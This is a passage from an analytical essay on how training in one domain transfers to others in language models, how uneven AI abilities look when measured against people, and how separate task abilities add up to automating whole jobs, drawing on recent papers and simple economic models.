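Mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise by training a model on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every copy in all four domains. The logic problems concerned an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. The table shows gains in percentage points.

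| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but mathematics training improved logic scores only about an eighth as much as logic training did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and few logic puzzles, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar divide. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains, while logic, simulation and reading tables improved mostly with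 training in their own domains.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The science questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. It reached 19.6% after mathematics training and 21.5% after logic training, but both scores are still worse than guessing, and the model may only have learned to finish its answers properly.

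Mathematics training seems to transfer less well to professional knowledge. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and improved at programming, but it got worse on tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Its average outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. A different model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so a decline is not inevitable. Even the link between mathematics and programming is unreliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised puzzle scores from 9.1% to 24.1% but made the model worse at programming.

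Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains that developers had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 in the others. These averages are sensitive to individual models. Two programming models from the same family gained 30 and 25 points in their own domain, and without them the average change in the trained domains would be slightly below zero.

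The limits on transfer are sharpest when models have to act and not just answer questions. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately in each of five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a search engine. Across the five runs, it gained an average of 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others. Household training raised its household score from 26.6 to 92.0 but its average elsewhere by only 3.1. Training in a simple grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

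Skills carried over much better within an environment than between environments. Training the model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. A company that automates one kind of office task might therefore be able to automate harder versions of it at little extra cost, but still need new training data for a different kind.

Mathematics, science and programming share enough that training in one often helps the others, while logic puzzles and unfamiliar environments mostly need their own training. But these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and added a short period of narrow training at the end. They do not measure how much the skills helped one another during the much longer first stage, when the models learned from general text. Broad transfer at that stage could produce a strong general factor even if later training were narrow.

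Weak transfer also doesn't stop one model from having many skills. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic problems together, the model scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. Models trained on only one domain each scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1%. A developer who pays for training in all three domains can therefore get all three skills with little loss in any of them. If some developers pay more than others, scores on the different tests will correlate across their models, much as in Burnham's contingent world.

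### Crystallised and fluid ability in models

Weak transfer is one reason to think that language models have mostly crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge and skills) and much less fluid intelligence. Ilić and Gignac proposed calling what benchmarks measure "artificial general achievement" for this reason. Krakauer traces a related argument to François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can make a model skilled with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason.

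Results from repeated attempts offer some support for this view. Before mathematics training, the Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues studied solved 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems on a typical attempt, and 90.0% at least once when given 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, it solved 33.5% on a typical attempt and 83.3% at least once in 1,024. This suggests that training made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without extending the range of problems it could solve.

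The evidence is mixed, however. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 90.0% to 83.3% is two problems, and a model with 1,024 attempts can get some answers right by luck. On the 2025 problems, the share solved at least once rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and on a puzzle called BoxNet it rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues argue that training could produce such gains by making rare strategies more common, without teaching the model new ones.

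The strongest reply is that a model can learn general methods for solving unfamiliar problems, such as working through cases or checking a result. These methods are crystallised because they come from training, but using them on a new problem is much of what people mean by fluid intelligence. For example, *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The models' scores on mathematics and science benchmarks improved, although the training included no problems from either subject. Habits that became more common in the games, including case-by-case analysis and calculating expected values, also appeared in the models' mathematical solutions.

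Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed the model's use of connecting words such as "But" and "So", which often mark a correction or an inference. Training by imitation changed many words unrelated to the problem. The model trained by reinforcement learning seems to have learned something about how to reason, which would help explain why it kept its other skills.

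A defender of the crystallised view can answer that the games only brought out mathematical methods the models had already learned from text, as Yang and colleagues suspect of logic training. That may be true, but both sides can accept that models learn reusable methods, and they would then disagree only about how well those methods transfer to material unlike what the models learned them from. In the smaller models tested so far, methods often transfer from logic or games to mathematics, but seldom from a simulated household to an online shop.

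## How uneven AI abilities are when measured against people

AI models can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, even if a single general factor accounts for every difference between the models. Suppose that a model's ability on a task is its own general level plus an offset for the task, and that the offset is the same for all models:

ability of model m on task t = gₘ + dₜ

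One unit is a standard deviation among people, and the average person scores 0 on every task. The offset is +3 for mathematics and −3 for spatial tasks.

| | General level | Mathematics | Spatial tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Middle model | 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Strongest model | 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| *Average person* | | *0* | *0* | *0* |

Mathematics and spatial ability have a correlation of 1 across the three models, because each step up in general level adds one unit to both. Yet every model is 6 units better at mathematics than at spatial tasks. This gap is a difference between the two tests' averages, which don't affect the correlation.

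Researchers often call such an uneven profile "jagged". The example shows that language models can be jagged even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities. The ADeLe Team, which develops a set of ability scales for AI, considers these two beliefs inconsistent. The team is right, however, that factor analysis will miss an ability that nearly every model has or nearly every model lacks.

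A perfect correlation doesn't show whether the gap is closing, either. If each step in general level added two units to spatial ability and one to mathematics, the gap between them would shrink from 6 to 5 to 4, but the correlation would still be 1. To measure unevenness, researchers need human scores and a way to put people and models on the same scale. They have tried several methods, each with its own assumptions.

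### A checklist with an educated adult at 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities out of 10 points each, so a system that matched a highly proficient, well-educated adult on all ten would score 100. They graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
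| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, meaning that neither could retain what it learned from recent experience, such as the ending of a draft novel a user had shown it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be the most important bottleneck. They warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

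Developers can work around the weakness by giving a model a very long text to reread each time, such as all the code for a project, or by connecting it to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long texts take a lot of computation to process and will not be enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. An employer may not care whether a system remembers a client or looks the client up in its notes, as long as the work gets done. The score of zero is therefore better evidence about the model on its own than about a product built around it.

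Under this method, evaluators judge whether a system can do what an educated adult could do, without testing a sample of people. A system that can do more gets no extra credit, so a model that only just matches that adult at mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that proves new theorems. The scores therefore understate the unevenness, because they measure how far a model falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them.

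### Intelligence tests written for people

A test with human norms can show where AI does better than people as well as where it does worse, at least up to the top of the test's scale. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave eleven parts of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale to six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers by the usual rules, under which the average person gets 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

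| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o's working memory score is 92 points above its perceptual reasoning score, a gap of about six standard deviations. The table looks much like the offset example, because all six models share the same strengths and weakness.

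The models' abilities were also uneven within perceptual reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person at working out which shapes would balance a scale, but scored in the bottom 0.1% at spotting what was missing from a picture. The researchers left out the parts of the test that require drawing or arranging blocks, where the models would probably have shown more weaknesses.

These percentiles show how rare a score is among people, not whether a model and a person with the same score have the same ability. In the human version of the digit test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person has to remember it. A language model that receives the digits as text can look back at them while it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote a harder test, with strings of up to 1,600 items, in which the model picks the matching string from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got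 every question right. A person reading from a page could do the same, slowly, without an exceptional memory.

Whether working memory is a strength or a weakness of AI depends on what the model has to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for working memory, while all six older models in the Wechsler study scored far above average on it. GPT-5 got full marks for remembering text but lost points for sounds, images and video, which the Wechsler study did not include under working memory.

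Human norms are also useful because abilities are correlated in people. Someone with an outstanding vocabulary is unlikely to be in the bottom 0.1% at completing visual patterns, so a psychologist can infer something about one from the other. That inference fails for the 2024 models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues caution against assuming that abilities have the same structure in machines as in the human brain.

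### Scales based on what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on the questions rather than on the test-takers. Its scheme, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

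To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers:

1. select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science
2. calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand
3. fit an S-curve through those rates
4. take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 4.3 on this scale. Adding hard questions to the test would lower its percentage of right answers but should leave its score about the same. Unlike a score on a general factor, this score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

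The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled were uneven in different ways. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Small models trained to imitate a large reasoning model kept much of its reasoning ability but had less knowledge. Fixed offsets are therefore a simplification, because training and size change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall level of ability.

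The method may make profiles look more even than they are. For example, suppose a question has a demand of 4 for mathematics and 3 for spatial reasoning. A model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in spatial reasoning will probably fail it because of the spatial part, but the failure counts against the model's mathematics because mathematics is the larger demand.

The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the ratings scored 0.84 for new questions of a familiar type, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy using only six of the ratings, so the 18 scales may not measure 18 separate abilities.

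Equal ADeLe levels are not equally impressive by human standards. The original rule of thumb was that each extra level makes a question ten times harder for people, in the sense that a tenth as many could answer it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human results from school assessments and reasoning tests. They write the share of the world's population that can answer a question at level L as

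p = B^(−L)

where B is how many times harder each level is than the one below. Their estimates of B were about 32 for the length of a task, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Three extra levels therefore cut the share of people who succeed about 33,000-fold for length but only about 130-fold for knowledge. For comprehension, higher levels were hardly any harder for people at all. A model with the same level on every scale could be very uneven compared with people. After adjusting the scales, Romero and colleagues conclude that AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

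That conclusion depends on estimates, because no test has a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers had language models estimate the worldwide success rate on each question from the results of the people who took it. To check this method, they had the models estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On an international school assessment, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted results correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the models made the estimates worse on that assessment.

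### People and models in the same table

The September 2026 extension of the ECI includes nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the AI models, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do about as well as guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite.

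The same thing happens in the offset example, where mathematics and spatial ability correlate at 1 across the three models. Adding the average person to the table lowers the correlation to −0.48, because the test-takers no longer all have the same offsets. So even when one factor is enough to describe a table of models, at least two are needed once people are included.

The extension uses four axes. Its developers named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

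| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best models in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, advanced mathematics | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general-knowledge quizzes from earlier years | Unknown, because the best models had no scores on them |

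AI's lead over people on science questions overstates its scientific ability. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should give 25%, so beating them takes little scientific ability. Experts scored 81% and the best model 95%, but these questions test recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

The comparisons on the other axes are less certain. In four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models ranked below average adults on fluid intelligence. The human levels for agentic capabilities are based on a few measurements. The developers also had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, because different groups of people had taken different benchmarks.

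The equations also assume that strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. This matters for automation because a worker who can't see the screen can't compensate by knowing more chemistry. The developers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the analysis was inconclusive.

### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single index. For each task i, they express the model's score xᵢ as a number of human standard deviations σᵢ above or below the human average μᵢ:

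zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Any value beyond a limit, such as +3 or −3, counts as the limit. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the index. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the N values around their average z̄:

J = √[Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²/N]

A model has an index of 0 if it is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task. Readers also need the average to tell these two cases apart.

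Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two of the company's models and two benchmarks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

People are uneven too. If two tasks correlate at 0.50 among people and scores follow a bell curve, the average person has an index of about 0.4 on those tasks. About 7% of people would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 0.3% would have one at least as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, is unusually uneven compared with people, but not extraordinarily so.

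The comparison favors the models because the two human averages come from different kinds of people. The mathematics average comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. If measured against ordinary adults, both models would have much higher values in mathematics and so a higher index.

The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is also partly due to the competition's maximum score. A perfect 15 gives a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2. The newer model had little room to score higher in mathematics, so almost any general improvement would have narrowed the gap.

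Limiting extreme values can have the same effect. With a limit of 3, the three models in the offset example have indices of 3, 2.5 and 2. The better models look more even, although the true gap is 6 in all three, because their mathematics scores stay at the limit while their spatial scores keep rising. To detect real evening out, researchers need tests hard enough that the strongest models still score below the limit.

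The choice of tasks also matters. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: mental abilities, practical skills and the tasks people actually use AI for. They note that nobody has established whether success on tests of mental abilities carries over to practical work, so an index built from practical skills would be more informative about jobs. But official lists of work skills have hundreds or thousands of entries, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary.

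### Whether profiles are evening out

The best evidence that AI abilities are becoming more even comes from the harder tests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave to successive models. Two of the tests pose the same kind of algebra problem, about shapes on balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three generations of Gemini.

| Test | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
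|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 61.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing visual patterns | 35.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 55.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The gap between words and pictures fell from 33 points to 20 and then disappeared. Both versions are now too easy to reveal a difference, so harder problems might bring the gap back. But the result doesn't fit well with the researchers' view that the models' design gives them a lasting bias towards language. They also describe visual-perceptual organisation as "largely stagnant", which was fair for the first few models, but the score in the last row then rose by 16 points between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because the test has only 49 pictures.

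The checklist scores, by contrast, became slightly less even from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points to 3.1 because most scores went up while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. The average score more than doubled.

The four-axis ECI's developers predict that the best models will match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 if recent trends continue. That would remove a weakness relative to people, but it wouldn't necessarily make the models' abilities more even, because their strengths may grow too.

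Some of those strengths already exceed what human norms can measure. Three of the six models in the Wechsler study reached the maximum of 150 for working memory, so the test cannot show whether later models are better.

Controlling robots is still one of AI's weaknesses, but how serious it is depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot.

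Specialised robot models are also improving quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but they learned both tasks from video after people demonstrated them by remote control.

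A company can combine a language model with a specialised system of this kind, so the combined system may not have the language model's weaknesses. But both parts have to work. For example, a perfect repair plan from the language model is of little use if the controller can't carry it out.

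## How separate abilities add up to an automated job

Most jobs consist of many tasks, so AI fully automates a job only when it can do the last remaining task at least as well as the person it would replace. This last-task model only illustrates how the general factor connects to jobs, since its numbers are invented and it ignores costs.

### When failures coincide

Suppose a job has 20 tasks and 95% of AI models pass each one, so the average model passes 19. If passes are independent, meaning that a model's result on one task is no guide to its results on the others, the share of models that pass all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the same models pass every task, the share is 95%.

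The table gives two values between these extremes, assuming that ability on each task follows a bell curve across models and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation.

| Correlation between tasks | Models that pass all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.73 | 77% |
| 1 | 95% |

The third row uses the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found between their benchmark tests. A strong general factor makes full automation more likely at a given average level of performance because it concentrates failures in a few weak models. When passes are independent, 57% of models fail exactly one or two tasks, and even one failure means the job still needs a person.

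A high correlation between abilities doesn't make a job automatable if every model fails one of its tasks. If 95% of models pass 19 of the 20 tasks and none passes the twentieth, no model can automate the job, even if ability on all 20 correlates perfectly. A weakness that all models share, like the fixed offset for spatial tasks in the earlier example, has this effect.

### Why the factor does not settle the order

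Now suppose that one general ability drives progress on every task and rises by 10 units a year. The time until AI automates a job depends on the task with the largest remaining gap:

years = largest remaining gap / 10

Suppose AI gains 10 units of ability a year. If the hardest task in AI research requires another 20 units and the hardest task in accounting requires another 30, AI automates research in two years and accounting in three. But if AI is 15 units weaker at that research task than its general ability suggests, perhaps because it is poor at judging which experiment is worth running, the gap becomes 35 units. AI then automates research in three and a half years, six months after accounting.

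The general factor is equally strong in both versions, because the weakness applies to every model.

### Gradual progress and sudden automation

Steady progress on tasks can look sudden at the level of whole jobs. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 job tasks that are at least partly text-based. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models' work was usable without edits about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by autumn 2025. Across all the models, the success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. The researchers call this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from failing nearly every task of some kind to passing nearly all of them.

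If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, which they regard as a fast scenario. Even at those rates, an AI that had to do 20 such tasks without help to finish a job would complete all 20 only 8% to 54% of the time, assuming its failures were independent. At a success rate of 70%, it would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Someone who tracked only complete successes would therefore see almost no progress for years and then a steep rise.

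People make mistakes too, so an employer may accept imperfect work. But the study left out tasks on which language models were unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, and those may be the last tasks to be automated in many jobs.

In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes a second route to sudden change. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The system did in two days what they estimated would take one person 12 years. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email the studies' authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet the process still needed an expert.

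Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weak point that holds back a whole system. Developers concentrate on such points once they become obvious, and fixing one can let the system use abilities it already had. For example, language models could summarise a book long before they could make attractive slides, because they had to build each slide by writing code. The quality of AI presentations jumped when Google's image generator became good enough to draw whole slides.

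The slides example also shows that fixing one weakness can expose another, since users could not edit the new slides. In the last-task model, a breakthrough finishes automating a job only if no other gap remains. Mollick sensibly advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, but it is hard to know in advance which bottleneck is the last.

Employers' incentives could make the change even more abrupt. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers a firm that could spend $10 million on automating one task. The firm must keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person, but if this is the only task left, it saves the whole wage and so has much more reason to invest. Imas concludes that jobs with few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, may be at greater risk than consulting, although AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks.

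### The speed limit from unautomated tasks

AI can speed up a job long before it automates all of it, but the remaining tasks limit the gain. If AI takes over a share f of the original working time and does that part s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to work done with AI. Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for computers that split a calculation into parts and run them at the same time.

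| Share of the work AI takes over | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI can do 90% of a job, even an infinitely fast AI makes the job only ten times faster, because a person still has to do the other tenth at the old speed. Automating the last few per cent matters most when AI is very fast. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the job's speed by five if AI works instantly, but only by about 1.3 if AI is ten times faster than a person.

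The formula assumes that the job always needs the same amount of each task. A research laboratory has more freedom, because it can move money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that still need people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), builds this into a model of research with human and machine inputs. Machines include AI as well as equipment such as microscopes. People can do every research task, machines can do some of them, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget to make the fastest progress:

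progress ∝ (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit the combined output. When θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average and there are no bottlenecks. When θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them rises without limit, their ordinary average rises without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

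The next table shows Jones's results for θ = −1 when a third of the budget initially goes to machines.

| Change | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| They also take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 times |
| They also take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 times |

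The 2.25 is the product of two equal gains. Machine tasks are a third of the work, so by Amdahl's law, removing their delay makes research 1.5 times faster. The laboratory can then spend the machine budget on people, which provides 1.5 times as much human work.

The figure of 225 assumes infinite productivity. If machines did half of the tasks at the start and became ten times as productive, taking over 90% of people's tasks would make research about 14 times faster. The range of tasks that AI can do still matters more than how well it does a few of them. With θ at −1, AI has to take over about half of people's research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible.

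These figures are very sensitive to θ. If it is −0.5 instead of −1, the 2.25 becomes 3.4 and the 225 becomes 3,375. Jones uses −1 because that was about the median in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study compared teams of people, and swapping one scientist for another may not have the same effect as giving a laboratory a better machine.

He also points out that a computer does regression calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't show whether the value is −1 or −0.5. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly every task is mental, and smaller ones in drug development, which needs physical experiments. AI research lies between them, since much of it is software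 but its experiments need computing power.

Economic history also suggests that the range of automated tasks matters. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. The estimate is rough because the economists relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated and when.

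The last research tasks may take a long time to automate. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% advance in AI technology reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage, so the share never reaches zero. If that percentage is also 1, doubling the level of technology cuts the share from 10% to 5%, and doubling it again cuts it to 2.5%. The last tasks are similarly slow to automate in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), where AI improves by accumulating data.

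Both results come from treating work as a continuous range of tasks. A real job has a limited number of tasks, so AI can become able to do even the last one. But if the results are roughly right, research could become many times faster while a few tasks still need people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that hard tasks need not prevent a rapid acceleration if automation advances quickly enough.

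### When AI takes over tasks that people do better

Employers sometimes have good reason to automate a task before AI matches the worker on it, although the last-task model assumes that they wait. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the quality of a job's output as the product of the quality of its tasks, and a worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The output quality is 4 × 4, or 16. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, worse than the worker's 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and the output quality rises to 3 × 8, or 24.

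Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find another reason, which is the order of the steps. In their model, a person has to check the output whenever AI hands work back. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one, and AI repeats the whole chain until the result is right. Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time using AI |
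|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The expected time is the checking time divided by the success rate. If the firm considers each step separately, a person is faster at the first two, so it gives only the third to AI. The total is then 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 units. If AI does all three, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. That means 3.9 attempts on average, each taking 4 units to check, for a total of 15.6. AI therefore takes over the second step, even though it fails at that step 70% of the time and a person would do it in about half the time.

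The saving depends on two generous assumptions: that failed attempts take no human time beyond checking, and that a person who looks only at the final output can catch an error from any earlier step. A wrong figure at the start of a financial report might not be visible at the end. In the model, a person also still checks the end of every chain, so chaining can greatly reduce human work without fully automating a job.

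Chaining can also make steady progress look sudden. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues measure AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, and from 0.5 to about 0.92, it gives AI only the easy step. Above that, it gives AI both steps together. A small improvement can therefore lead to a large reorganisation, even if it doesn't fix a particular weakness of the kind Mollick describes.

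The evidence from real work is weaker than the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined a US government list of occupational tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Chains of consecutive tasks done by AI averaged only 1.45 tasks, though this was longer than when the order was shuffled. After they adjusted for the kind of work, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. They describe these results as associations, not proof that automating one task causes the next to be automated. Chains were also longer than chance would produce in a second dataset, where practitioners had recorded the order.

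### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether AI research is automated "first" depends on whether it is compared with all work, most work or most computer work. It cannot be automated after all work has been, because it is part of all work. Logic alone does not settle the other two comparisons.

A made-up economy shows how much the choice matters. It has ten occupations of equal size, plus AI research, which employs too few people to affect the totals.

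| Work | Years until AI fully automates each occupation |
|---|---|
| Five computer occupations | 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 |
| Five physical occupations | 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 |
| AI research | 5 |

AI automates most computer work by year 4, when it automates the third of the five occupations. It automates AI research in year 5. By year 9 it has automated six of the ten occupations, and so most work of all kinds, and by year 20 it has automated all work. Two forecasters can agree on all these dates even if one says that AI research is automated after most computer work and the other says that it is automated before most work of all kinds.

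The gap between forecasts for broad automation and for full automation of AI research can also depend on how each is defined. If AI does 18 of the 20 tasks in every occupation, including AI research, and all tasks take equal time, it does 90% of all work but has not fully automated any job. A forecaster who defines broad automation as 90% of tasks would say it has arrived, while full automation of AI research still requires the last two tasks. Much of the gap between those two dates would come from the definitions. A fair comparison would use the same standard for both, such as when AI can do every task in AI research and when it can do every task in more than half of other occupations.

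### Capability and adoption

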